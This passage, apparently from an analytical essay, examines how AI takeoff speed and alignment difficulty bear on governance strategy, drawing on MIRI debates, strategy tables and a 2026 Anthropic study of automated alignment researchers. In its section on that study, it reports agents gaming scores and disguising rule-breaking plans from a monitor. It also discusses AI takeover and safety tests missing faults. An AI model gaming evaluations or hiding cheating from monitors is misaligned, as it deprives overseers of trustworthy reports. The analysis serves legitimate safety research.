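The same quantity affects whether misaligned AI could cause human extinction. As long as AI systems need people to run power stations and chip factories, killing everyone would also disable the AI. In Cotra's example, this could change if an AI could easily make a plague and then copy itself into self-replicating computers that survive without people. If that technology is a century away at the old pace of progress, it is 50 years away at twice that pace and one year away at 100 times that pace.

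Takeoff speed also affects whether to slow AI down. Cotra would like a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before having to deal with the technology of 2200. This implies 50 to 100 years of progress per calendar year, even after the slowdown. Someone who expects only two years of progress per calendar year thinks society will have 50 years for the same adjustment without any slowdown, and may reasonably worry more about delaying the benefits.

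### People who want opposite policies

On the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025, Cotra said she saw a very strong correlation between how much people expect AI to speed up science and industry and how worried they are. In her experience, reasonable people who want to accelerate AI tend to think its benefits will take 50 or 100 years to spread by default, and would like to cut that to 35. People worried about extinction expect AI to overturn society in a few years or less, and would like to stretch that to perhaps ten. Rob Wiblin, the host, noted that the two groups might be aiming for the same speed from opposite directions.

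On Cotra's figures, the people who want to slow AI down would accept a faster transition than the people who want to speed it up would. If those figures are typical, most of the disagreement about policy comes from different forecasts and very little from different preferences. But Cotra was summarising her conversations and had no survey to show how typical the figures are.

Some thoughtful people expect AI to add 0.3 percentage points to annual economic growth, and others expect growth to peak at 1,000% a year or more. Wiblin called it "incredibly decision-relevant" to find out who is right, and he thinks almost anyone who moved from one end of this range to the other would change what they work on. That is probably true, but few people are likely to change their views that much. Someone who goes from expecting a three-year takeoff to expecting a two-year one may have no reason to act differently.

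More argument may not settle the disagreement, because each side has an explanation for the other's mistake. People who expect little change point out that the richest economies have grown at about 2% a year for more than a century, through electrification, television and computers, and that enthusiasts predicted a boom each time. People who expect explosive growth look back several thousand years, to when growth was perhaps 0.1% a year. They think their opponents always assume some bottleneck but can't name one that would keep growth near 2%.

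Cotra would rather look for early evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. A company could keep its best systems to itself, so even a takeoff with plenty of warning signs might look sudden to everyone outside the company. She would like companies to publish their highest internal test scores every three months, whether or not they are releasing a product. She would also like to know what share of their code changes AI has both mostly written and mostly reviewed, since having people approve everything limits how fast progress can go.

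If such reports gave the world 6 to 18 months' notice of superintelligence, Cotra would want companies to move as much AI labour as possible from improving AI to protecting people from later systems. The leading company would have little selfish reason to do this alone, because a competitor could catch up. Her plan therefore depends on a public warning clear enough to make coordination possible, and a takeoff lasting weeks would leave no time to carry it out.

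### How much of this is about timelines

Cotra writes that the disagreement is "secretly still mostly about timelines". Many people who aren't worried expect AGI soon but think AI will take a very long time to transform the physical world. Under a stricter definition of AGI, they would have long timelines.

At a conference in New York, she saw how much depends on what people mean by "AGI". The moderator of her panel defined it as AI that can do everything humans can do, and seven or eight of the ten panellists expected it by 2030. Yet eight thought AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When she asked about this, some of them backed away from the definition and said that we more or less have AGI already.

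So part of the dispute is about labels, but some of it would remain even if everyone agreed on the words and the final date. Suppose two people expect physical technology to make 120 years' worth of progress, measured at the old pace, between 2030 and 2050. One expects steady progress at 6 times the old pace, while the other expects the old pace for 19 years and then 101 years' worth of progress in the last one. They have the same timeline for the technology of 2050, but a six-month lead amounts to at most 3 years of progress at the old pace on the first forecast and about 50 on the second. Treating takeoff as a timeline to a later event misses this difference, which is the one that bears on decisive strategic advantage.

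Timelines and takeoff speed are also hard to separate when comparing people's views. Cotra notes that people who expect a slower takeoff probably expect AGI later too, so if they also worry less, the later date could be part of the reason. But smoother progress can bring AGI sooner, and a commenter on *Gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* accepts this for a fixed level of difficulty. A correlation between worry and expected takeoff speed therefore can't by itself show which of the two beliefs explains the worry.

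### The exchange under *The Problem*

A long argument in 2025 among people who all take the danger seriously shows more clearly what depends on takeoff speed. It began with *The Problem*, an introduction to AI extinction risk published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI expects human-level AI to lead quickly to superintelligence. Its research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% without an aggressive policy response, and they want governments to halt AI development.

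Ryan Greenblatt, Shlegeris's colleague at Redwood Research, disputed the claim in *The Problem* that AI vastly outstrips people at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. He thought this was false for chess, mathematics, essay writing and programming, among other things. A defender of the text conceded that the claim was hyperbolic. Chess programs took about 40 years to go from comparable with humans to far beyond them, and Go programs took about eight. The defender proposed saying instead that once AI becomes competitive with professionals, people usually can't compete with it within a handful of years.

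Shlegeris replied that this milder wording made the case for AI takeover much more complicated. If there are several years between AI that is about as good as people at a broad range of work and superintelligence, it will be much more obvious to everyone that AI is a huge deal. Researchers can study when such systems become misaligned and test remedies. They can also use the systems for alignment work, probably while keeping them under control. He put the chance of AI takeover at about 35%. Another critic thought that a three-year window with near-human AI made takeover about a third as likely.

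On this evidence, takeoff speed explains part of the gap between MIRI and its critics, but Yudkowsky denied that a gradual takeoff would remove the central problem. He compared AI to a dragon growing up in a city. Whether it takes a day or a decade to grow, its owners must at some point rely on their experience with the baby dragon, however extensive, to control an adult that could burn the city down, and a mistake then would be fatal.

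Shlegeris agreed that nobody can remove all the risk from that step, but thought the amount of risk depends on which abilities appear first. If AI systems start plotting against people long before they could win, researchers can catch them and test ways to stop them. If the systems become far more capable than people long before they start plotting, they can help with alignment in the meantime. Either way, a slow takeoff puts more calendar time between the two developments. Shlegeris admitted that his arguments weren't very robust. Yudkowsky answered that many things would change at once between the harmless systems and the lethal ones, and that people would fail to foresee some of them.

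Greenblatt tried to show how much alignment research AI systems could do in a short window. He imagined well-aligned systems doing about three million years of human work per year, with each copy running 50 times faster than a person. If developers used a fifth of this labour for alignment, the systems could do as much in two months as 10,000 top experts could in about eight years. He argued that anyone who still expected disaster would have to believe that takeoff was very fast, that alignment was very hard, or perhaps that a shortage of computing power would hold up the work. But he assumed that the systems were already well aligned, and the MIRI commenter he was debating doubted that developers would get that far.

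Elsewhere in the discussion Shlegeris, commenting as Buck, listed his disagreements with MIRI and marked those he thought were largely consequences of takeoff speed. One he marked was whether humanity would be doomed even with a ten-year pause in which people could use AGI to help align superintelligence. He understood Yudkowsky to think so, though another commenter thought Yudkowsky would see noticeably better odds in that case and still bet against humanity. But this disagreement doesn't follow from takeoff speed, because both sides are imagining the same ten years. They must disagree about something else, such as how hard alignment is or how well people would use the time.

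Shlegeris also thinks that changing how companies behave could reduce the risk substantially without much help from governments. Takeoff speed does seem relevant here, because a careful company can do much more with several years of near-human AI than with a few weeks. But a commenter pointed out that nearly all companies would have to be careful, and couldn't see how to stop the others from being reckless in the meantime. Shlegeris said he would also ask governments for different things, and in a different way, but he didn't say what.

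He listed separately his doubts about MIRI's strategy, including whether Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares should be public intellectuals on AI. He could hold those doubts even if he fully agreed with MIRI about takeoff. For some other critics, takeoff isn't the main issue. Bayesian Investor's *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025) lists alignment difficulty as the biggest disagreement with MIRI, and the expected transition from human-level AI to superintelligence as a related one. This critic opposes a long halt but strongly supports MIRI's advice to build an "off switch" for AI development.

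Disagreement about takeoff speed may explain different risk estimates without leading to different plans, as the philosopher Will MacAskill's views illustrate. In his response to *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which criticized his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, his best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, a year will bring three to five years of progress at current rates. Others expect ten years' worth or more, and he thinks this might well be why he is more optimistic than people such as Shulman. He puts the risk from AI at 1–10%, depending on the exact definition. Yet he describes his overall strategy as the same as that of Shulman, Christiano, Greenblatt and Shlegeris, who are more worried. That strategy is to do many things that each help a bit, including preparing ways to slow AI down when it starts to improve itself rapidly.

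## Arguments that strategy depends on how hard alignment is

Taking many steps that each help a little works only if the steps don't undermine one another. In *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023), the AI governance researcher Sammy Martin argues that some would. Steps that are very useful or even necessary if alignment is easy could, in the extreme, cause an existential catastrophe if it is hard. For example, helping a careful company build powerful AI first is a reasonable plan if the company can control what it builds, but it brings disaster sooner if nobody can.

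### Manheim's three possibilities

In 2022 the researcher David Manheim was answering a suggestion that governance would be useless in a fast takeoff, because governments, companies and individuals couldn't react in time. He thought there was still a lot that governance could do before the takeoff began, and that what it should do depended on which of three possibilities about alignment was true:

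- *Alignment by default*: ordinary training produces AI with goals close enough to human values, even if nobody makes a particular effort.
- *Prosaic alignment*: alignment is somewhat difficult, but researchers can develop methods that work. Some systems will be aligned, and others may well not be unless someone checks them.
- *Provable alignment*: the only thing that works is a kind of proof that nobody can currently give, so almost all early attempts at AGI are dangerous.

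Crossing these with takeoff speed gives six cases.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment by default | Early in the takeoff, get people and AI systems to cooperate under rules they all understand. Later, AI systems replace or improve human institutions | Very little, because AI systems soon replace or improve human institutions |
| Prosaic alignment | Before AGI, monitor progress, write standards and build safety norms. When AGI arrives, make sure every early system goes through thorough alignment procedures | The same preparation, but nearly all of it has to be in place before AGI |
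| Provable alignment | Prevent dangerous systems, perhaps with a kind of policing that lets other AI work continue | Prevent dangerous systems before anyone can build them, perhaps through intensive monitoring or limits on computing power |

What governments need to do depends on how hard alignment is, and they have less time to do it once AGI is close if takeoff is fast. Manheim concludes that greater difficulty and greater speed both shift the useful work to the period before AGI, so for his purposes they are effectively a single dimension. This seems right about when to act but not about what to do. In a fast takeoff, a government that expects prosaic alignment to work should prepare tests for new systems, while one that expects only provable alignment to work should prepare to stop people from building them, because no system could pass a sound test.

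Manheim suggests some measures that would help in every case: monitoring computing power and AI capabilities, greatly improving computer security at AI companies, and building norms of careful development. But he admits that, on his analysis, the vast majority of governance work matters only if takeoff is slow and alignment is relatively easy, and is otherwise irrelevant or sometimes harmful.

### Whether difficulty is independent of speed

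Manheim presented alignment difficulty as independent of takeoff speed and timelines. A commenter disagreed, partly because a faster takeoff leaves less time to solve the problem. Manheim replied that having less time makes alignment harder in practice but doesn't make the problem itself harder, and the commenter accepted the distinction.

The commenter's other reason was about the problem itself. Pessimists such as Yudkowsky expect AI's abilities to suddenly extend much further at some point, and they expect whatever had kept it willing to accept correction to fail then. Someone who expects gradual improvement has less reason to think that today's methods will suddenly stop working. People also cite human evolution as evidence both that intelligence can jump and that a newly intelligent creature stops pursuing what the process that shaped it was selecting for. A jump could also mean that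 AI becomes useful for alignment research only after it has become dangerous.

The commenter thought the connection was imperfect, since someone could expect a jump and still think prosaic alignment would work if AI from before the jump was good enough to help solve the problem. Manheim's table therefore still holds, but some of its cells are more likely than others. As with timelines and takeoff speed, the connection also makes it harder to tell which belief explains a person's worry. Here, both beliefs could come from a shared assumption about jumps.

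### Three strategies and when each is best

In 2024 Martin, Justin Bullock and Corin Katzke compared three broad strategies for governing AI:

- *Cooperative development* uses national and international regulation to keep trustworthy developers ahead. Those developers use aligned AI to build defences against dangerous AI, and no single project controls the technology.
- *Strategic advantage* has the United States or a group of allies take over their AI companies, in law or in practice, and race to a dominant position.
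- *Global moratorium* halts or greatly slows development above a certain level of capability, mainly through international control of chips and large training runs, until it is safer to proceed.

They list Christiano, Shulman and Anthropic among supporters of cooperative development, and MIRI among supporters of a moratorium. They say the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made one of the clearer cases for strategic advantage.

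They define timelines as the time until AI can fully replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. They rate alignment difficulty on Martin's ten-level scale. At the easy levels, alignment is achievable with current methods, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers. At the moderate levels, it is achievable with experimental methods, including tools that look for signs of deception inside the network. At the hard levels, it needs fundamentally new approaches or is impossible. The table shows roughly what they favour for each combination of timeline and difficulty.

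| | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if timelines are extremely short | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderate | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative development with much stronger institutions, or strategic advantage in some cases | Cooperative development |
| Hard | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative development |

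Cooperative development is their default because it has the fewest built-in risks and can turn into either of the others later. But it needs time for regulations to mature and for the whole of society to adopt defensive technology. If AI arrives within five years, they think the incentives to race would be too strong and dangerous uses would spread before the defences did. A single dominant project could prevent that, and could also apply as much alignment research as it wanted without needing competitors to do the same. However, the world would depend on that project staying honest and competent, and the project could provoke an arms race that would be very hard to stop.

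If alignment is hard, it makes no difference who wins the race, because nobody will control what the winner builds. This is why the bottom row lists a moratorium. If transformative AI is more than 20 years away, however, the authors think cooperative development may be better even when alignment is hard, since researchers might find a safer kind of AI and campaigners might waste their political influence by asking for a halt too early. They also favour a moratorium if transformative AI arrives by about 2027, even if alignment is easy, because society would have no time to prepare for misuse and conflict.

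The entries are the authors' judgements, not outputs of a model. In the right-hand column, where AGI is more than 20 years away, the strategy is the same at every level of difficulty, so someone sure of that timeline could choose a strategy without knowing how hard alignment is. In the other columns, the strategy depends on difficulty. Timelines matter too, since someone who expects hard alignment would choose a moratorium if AGI were 10 years away and cooperative development if it were 30. This partly reverses Wentworth's conclusion that the distinction between 10, 30 and 100 years rarely matters, but the two claims are compatible because Wentworth was writing about what researchers should study, and a moratorium is a choice for governments.

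The authors also assume that the reader starts with no preference among the strategies, so a reader who strongly expects strategic advantage to cause a war should rate that strategy lower in every cell. They treat all three strategies as possible, though they think cooperative development would be the easiest to get governments to adopt and a moratorium the hardest.

### Choosing without knowing the difficulty

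Each cell in the table gives the best strategy for someone who knows how hard alignment is, but nobody knows this. A commenter argued that the table is therefore too favourable to going ahead. In the commenter's view, losing control of AI would be so much worse than delaying it that even a modest probability of hard alignment should favour a moratorium, unless the moratorium had a reasonable chance of preventing good AI from ever being built.

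Martin partly agreed. He said that using probabilities instead of certainties would probably strengthen the case for a moratorium, especially for someone who thinks short timelines or hard alignment quite likely. But he argued that a moratorium has downsides besides delay. If careful developers stop and others don't, a reckless developer may build misaligned AI anyway, and the careful ones will have given up their chance to build defences against it. He called a half-successful moratorium "the worst of all worlds" if alignment is feasible.

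An illustration with invented numbers shows how the two arguments fit together. Proceeding is worth 100 if alignment is easy and 0 if it is hard. A moratorium that holds is worth 80, because it is safe but delays the benefits, and one that half fails is worth 40. Let *h* be the probability that alignment is hard and *m* the probability that a moratorium holds:

> Value of proceeding = 100(1 − *h*)
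>
> Value of a moratorium = 80*m* + 40(1 − *m*) = 40 + 40*m*

Proceeding is better only when *h* is below 0.6 − 0.4*m*.

| Chance that a moratorium holds | Value of a moratorium | Proceed only if the chance of "hard" is below |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80 | 20% |
| 75% | 70 | 30% |
| 50% | 60 | 40% |
| 0% | 40 | 60% |

The commenter is right that the probability of hard alignment doesn't have to be high to justify a moratorium. If the moratorium is sure to hold, anything above 20% is enough. But Martin is also right that the threshold depends on how a moratorium might fail. If it holds only half the time, the threshold rises to 40%. If a half-failed moratorium is worth 0 instead of 40, which is closer to what he had in mind, the threshold becomes 60%.

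People can therefore disagree about a moratorium while agreeing about alignment. Two people who both see a 30% chance that alignment is "hard" should make opposite choices if one is sure that a moratorium would hold and the other gives it an even chance. But if two people agree that a moratorium has an even chance of holding, they should both proceed even if one puts the chance of "hard" alignment at 10% and the other at 30%. In this illustration, the chance that alignment is "hard" is also the chance that proceeding leads to disaster, so their disagreement about difficulty accounts for the whole difference between their risk estimates but does not change what either wants to do.

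For someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that alignment is hard and a 50% chance that a moratorium would hold, proceeding has an expected value of 70 and a moratorium 60. Learning for certain how hard alignment is would raise the expected value to 88, a gain of 18. Learning whether a moratorium would hold would raise it to 75, a gain of 5. Other payoffs could change which answer is more valuable, and probably no one could learn either for certain in advance.

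The illustration also gives a moratorium the same value whether alignment is easy or hard, although a partly failed one would presumably be worse if alignment is hard. It also combines cooperative development and strategic advantage into one option. The commenter thought the case for racing required much more than a good chance that alignment is easy, including confidence of winning and confidence that the winner would use the power well. Martin opposes racing on current evidence and thinks it is still worth trying to cooperate with rivals he considers dangerous.

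People also disagree about whether a moratorium would hold. One critic of the 2024 analysis thought a moratorium would require controlling personal computers worldwide, because more efficient methods would eventually let people build dangerous AI on them. The critic thought that stopping large training runs would buy a year or two at best. The commenter who favoured a moratorium compared the task to controlling pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that people use to make methamphetamine, and expected many years to pass between the first superintelligence built on a multi-billion-dollar budget and one built on a few consumer chips. The critic replied that pseudoephedrine controls are only mostly effective, which isn't good enough if a single failure could kill most of humanity. If the gap between those two systems is many years long, that objection is much weaker, because a moratorium would have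 to control only the largest projects at first.

### Anthropic's plan for three cases

AI developers have to choose what to work on before anyone knows how hard alignment is. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is an early plan for making that choice. The company thought making advanced AI safe could plausibly be anything from very easy to impossible, and it described three scenarios.

| | What would be true | What Anthropic would do |
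|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing methods are already largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse, job losses and shifts in power between countries | Speed up beneficial uses, reduce near-term harms, perhaps help governments with the wider disruption |
| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible, but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it | Identify the risks, and find and spread safe ways to train powerful AI |
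| Pessimistic | Nobody can control AI that is broadly more capable than people | Collect evidence that safety methods fail, and raise the alarm so that the world can prevent the development of dangerous AI |

Anthropic called its plan a portfolio approach. It concentrated on the intermediate scenarios, where it expected its research to make the most difference, while trying to stay useful in the other two. It planned to develop better methods for making AI safe and better tests of whether those methods worked. If alignment turned out to be impossible, the methods' failure would be an important sign of that, and the tests would help convince everyone else.

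A company can spread its research over several scenarios more easily than it can hedge its decision to train a more powerful model, which is a yes-or-no choice. Anthropic argued that safety researchers need the most advanced models because the most serious problems may appear only in AI close to human level. In the pessimistic scenario, building those models adds to the danger that the research is supposed to reveal. Anthropic acknowledged this trade-off and said that in a nearly pessimistic scenario the right response might be to halt AI progress while the research caught up.

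To act on such a plan, Anthropic has to recognise which scenario it is in, and it made finding out one of its top priorities. It also warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. It concluded that it should always act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario unless it had sufficient evidence that it wasn't, but it didn't say how much evidence would be sufficient.

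### The August 2026 study of automated alignment researchers

Some of the most relevant recent evidence comes from Anthropic. In April 2026, *Automated Alignment Researchers* described an experiment in which Claude models looked for better ways to use weak AI to supervise the training of stronger AI. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether Claude could also fix ten well-known faults in other models, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

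For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and tried it on a small open model, with about half an hour on one chip for each attempt. A separate program scored the result on three to five public tests, and the agents shared their findings. They weren't allowed to train on the tests or copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

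According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and in almost every case they reduced the fault in simulated conversations designed to provoke it.

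The agents also did better than people. Chen and colleagues gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours each to devise a method. For deception, the researchers' methods closed 20% of the gap on average, and the agents' best methods closed 85%. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because each researcher had one attempt and couldn't improve it after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150.

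Another part of the study is closer to the situation that matters for takeoff, in which AI helps align a more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8, which had been through only a small part of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it reached a score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. This is encouraging, but the two models were close in capability, at 156 and 158 on a standard index, so the result doesn't show that the same approach would work if the successor were far more capable than anything supervising it.

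On balance, the study is evidence that alignment is easier, at least for faults that people already know how to measure. The fixes mostly worked on unfamiliar tests and larger models, where one might reasonably have expected them to fail. The study also gives some support to Greenblatt's hope, in the exchange under *The Problem*, that AI could do a great deal of alignment research in a short time.

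### Why this doesn't settle the matter for superintelligence

The agents could make progress because someone had already built tests for each fault. Unnoticed faults have no tests, and faults that appear only during days of independent work would make every experiment much slower. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment might then improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get. They also found that when the agents worked towards a single test, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) describes the general problem as a gap between what developers want and the measurable substitute they train for, and argues that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps. A method that works on today's models might therefore fail on later ones.

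The agents sometimes exploited such gaps themselves. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, about 2.4%. Mostly the agents resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, but sometimes they disguised plans that broke the rules. Anthropic thinks the monitor probably caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal it in its written reasoning. The company warns that future models may not.

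Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute had set out a more fundamental difficulty in May. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if the AI doing the research isn't trying to deceive anyone. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can safely give a very capable AI the chance to cause a catastrophe and see whether it takes it. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply.
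2. Human judgement about this is unreliable in systematic ways, so AI trained on human approval will make mistakes that people tend not to notice.
3. Someone then has to combine many results into one estimate of the risk. The results may share the same mistaken assumption, particularly if copies of one model produced them.
4. In most sciences later experiments reveal such mistakes. Here, the first sign of a mistake could be the release of a misaligned AI.

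The third step can make a large numerical difference. Suppose a system passes five safety tests, each with a 10% chance of missing a serious fault. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000. If instead they all rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all of them miss the fault when it is false, the chance is at least 1 in 10.

Some people who expect alignment to be easy would reject the fourth step. They think developers can fail many times and recover by learning from each failure, as engineers do when a bridge falls. Developers have been able to do this so far. As with Yudkowsky's dragon, the disagreement is about whether they still can once a system is capable enough to prevent anyone from correcting it. Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument but don't measure how often safety assessments would go wrong. They describe two possible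 remedies: training AI on tasks that people can check, in the hope that good performance carries over, and breaking hard judgements into parts that people can check. They think neither is ready but don't claim that either is impossible.

There is also recent evidence that safety tests can miss serious faults in current models. In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that it had received no warning of such severe misalignment from its pre-release checks. It has since added tests for the behaviour, and found that the biased reasoning it was investigating had become less common in successive models. This fits the view that alignment is easy, in which developers find faults and correct them, except that Anthropic found this fault after release.

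How much this evidence should change someone's mind depends on how likely we would be to see it if alignment were hard. Suppose someone puts the chance that alignment is hard at 30%, and thinks results as good as those of August 2026 had a 90% chance of appearing if alignment is easy and a 60% chance if it is hard. The 60% is high because, as Anthropic warned in 2023, alignment may look easy until late even if it is hard. That person should lower their estimate only to about 22%. With the payoffs used earlier, they would still choose a moratorium if they were sure it would hold, and would still proceed if it had an even chance of holding.

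## Arguments about takeoff dynamics, and whether early AGI means fast takeoff

In Anthropic's August 2026 study, Sonnet 5 worked on aligning Opus 4.8, and the two models were only two points apart on a standard capability index. If later generations are equally close, methods that work on one have a good chance of working on the next. Whether they will be that close depends on takeoff dynamics.

### Smooth progress or jumps

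If progress is smooth, each generation of AI is only a little more capable than the last one people tested. Developers can use each generation to help align the next, and a method that is starting to fail will probably cause small problems before large ones. If abilities jump, a new system may do things nobody has thought to test for, such as recognising a test and behaving well only until it ends.

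A company that expects smooth progress can reasonably let test results from one model guide how it handles the next. A company that expects jumps should take precautions before it knows what a new model can do, for example by keeping the model off the internet until testers have finished. It should also put less weight on earlier models' good safety record, because those models came before the jump.

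In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post about his 2023 model, Davidson gives about a 6% chance to a substantial discontinuity around the human range, meaning more than ten years of progress at the previous rate happening all at once, though he notes that this wasn't the main focus of his research. Even without a discontinuity, he gives about a 15% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year.

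The size of each step also depends on how often developers test their models, so testing too rarely can turn smooth progress into jumps. Davidson measures progress in *effective compute*, the computing power used for training, adjusted for better algorithms. He expects it to rise more than 5-fold a year during takeoff, and possibly 100-fold. If developers thoroughly test a model every three months, each tested model will have about 1.5 times the effective compute of the last one at the lower rate, and about 3 times at the higher rate. If they test once a year, the steps will be 5-fold and 100-fold.

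Small steps in AI capability make it more likely that what developers learn just before AI becomes too powerful to correct will still apply afterward, but they don't remove Yudkowsky's worry about the growing dragon.

### One leader or several

If one developer is far ahead, people worried about the danger can concentrate on that developer. It can pause to do safety work without losing its lead, so persuading its managers or getting its government to supervise it might be enough to get that work done. But nobody else could easily stop it from misusing its power, so a good plan would also need outside checks on it. If several developers are level, one company's restraint achieves much less because the others carry on. Reducing the danger then requires rules that apply to all the developers and ways to verify that they comply.

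A fast takeoff could also reduce the number of leaders, because it can make a six-month lead decisive, as Cotra argues. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that rivals might attack first to prevent this. They acknowledge that the technology might spread quickly enough to preserve a balance of power. The paper's many authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark.

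Companies that are close together today therefore may not still be close when coordination matters most. This is a reason to negotiate early, while no company or country can be confident of winning. Among other measures, Chan and colleagues suggest preparing tools to verify agreements on the pace of AI, and considering limits on how much capabilities may increase within a given period. Such limits could also keep the steps between generations small.

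### Which feedback loop drives progress

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes three feedback loops that could accelerate AI progress. AI could improve AI software, chip technology, or chip production. The table shows how the loops differ and what each might mean for a government.

| What AI improves | How soon the gains arrive | What a government could do |
|---|---|---|
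| Software, including algorithms, training data and training methods | Almost immediately, because developers can put the better model straight to work on the next one | Require companies to report how far AI has automated their research, and place auditors inside them |
| Chip technology | After manufacturers start making the new designs, which can take years | Monitor chip designers and manufacturers |
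| Chip production | After companies build new factories, which can also take years | Monitor or restrict factories and the equipment they need |

A company could run the software loop on chips it already owns, so outsiders might not notice for some time, and controls on new chips would do little to slow it at first. A loop that needs new factories would involve suppliers in many countries, so governments would have more warning and more places to intervene.

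Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out another feedback loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data that improve AI further. They think this is clearly already happening at individual companies. A rule that restricted only automated research would not restrict this loop.

### The case for early AGI with a slow takeoff

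In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that many at the company thought short timelines and a slow takeoff were the safest combination. One reason was that shorter timelines might leave less of a *compute overhang*, unused computing power that developers could suddenly use to build more capable AI.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the fullest version of the case. Its two writers weren't entirely convinced by it, and they had no contact with OpenAI's leaders. The argument runs roughly as follows:

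1. A slow, smooth takeoff is safer than a fast one with jumps.
2. Such a takeoff is more likely if AGI comes early. Only a handful of companies would have to coordinate, most of them acknowledged the risk, and less spare computing power would have built up.
3. Time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, because researchers can study very powerful systems and governments often act only once they have seen what such systems do.
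4. It can therefore be worth giving up some time before takeoff to get more time during it.

The writers accept that late AGI with an equally slow takeoff would be safer still, so their argument depends on early AGI making a slow takeoff more likely. If it does, a leading developer might be right to hurry, and a ban on large training runs could backfire. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If that growth continued during a two-year ban, developers would have about 11 times as much computing power at the end of the ban as at the start, and the first training runs afterwards could produce a jump in capabilities.

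### Objections to the overhang argument

The example assumes that chip production would continue at the same pace during the ban. A commenter on the post thinks restrictions on chip factories might be easier to coordinate than restrictions on software, because the factories depend on a large and fragile supply chain across several countries. A government that wants a ban could try to restrict chip production too. Companies might also order fewer chips if they couldn't use them for large training runs.

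The overhang argument also supports only some ways of reaching AGI sooner. Using existing chips sooner reduces the amount of unused computing power, but buying many more chips could encourage manufacturers to build factories, which would leave developers with more computing power during takeoff.

Some overhang would exist even if developers had no idle chips. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a developer that has just trained an AI to do AI research can immediately run many copies. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level in AI research, at running costs similar to today's, one leading developer's current computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Reaching AGI early would reduce this overhang only to the extent that developers had fewer chips by then.

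Another objection is that companies can't choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. A commenter who made this point still thought hurrying might be a good bet, and used two possible worlds to illustrate why. In the first, takeoff can be fast and alignment is hard, so humanity has no chance of surviving if companies hurry and a 1% chance if they don't. In the second, overhangs matter a lot and alignment is merely tricky, so hurrying might raise the chance of survival from 5% to 50%. If the two worlds are equally likely, the overall chance is 25% with hurrying and 3% without. Nearly all of this advantage comes from the guess that hurrying could raise the chance from 5% to 50% in the second world, and Altman's defenders would need to show that it could.

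Even if a pause creates an overhang, it may gain time overall. Another commenter guessed that better chips and better algorithms contribute about equally to progress. On that guess, AI would later make up about half the progress lost in a six-month pause, because chips would keep improving while algorithms didn't. The world would gain six months at the current level of AI but lose about three later, when AI is more dangerous.

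On these figures, a pause is worthwhile unless a month during takeoff is worth more than two months before it. A third commenter thought time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research, in which case losing three months of takeoff would be as bad as losing 30 ordinary months. Both figures are guesses, but people who agree about the size of the overhang could disagree about a pause because they value time during takeoff differently.

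The case for easy coordination has also weakened since 2023, because xAI is now much closer to the leading companies. The two writers warned that more intense competition could cancel the benefit of a small overhang. They also saw a possible reason to wait: if people understood the risk much better, later companies might be more cautious than current ones.

### How Davidson's model works

Davidson's model seems to contradict Altman's claim, because it implies that if AGI is easier to build, it comes sooner and takeoff is faster. Davidson gets his estimates roughly as follows:

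1. He estimates how much computing power it would take to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020. His median is 10³⁶ operations, though he is very uncertain about this.
2. He estimates how much less it would take to train AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in the economy. His best guess is that AGI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as this weaker AI.
3. He projects spending on AI, and how much the research it pays for will improve chips and algorithms. He expects spending to accelerate as AGI gets closer.
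4. He adds the research that AI will do itself. By the time AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in the economy, he expects it to have automated perhaps 20% to 40% of those in AI research, making progress about 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. The effect grows as AI automates more of the work.
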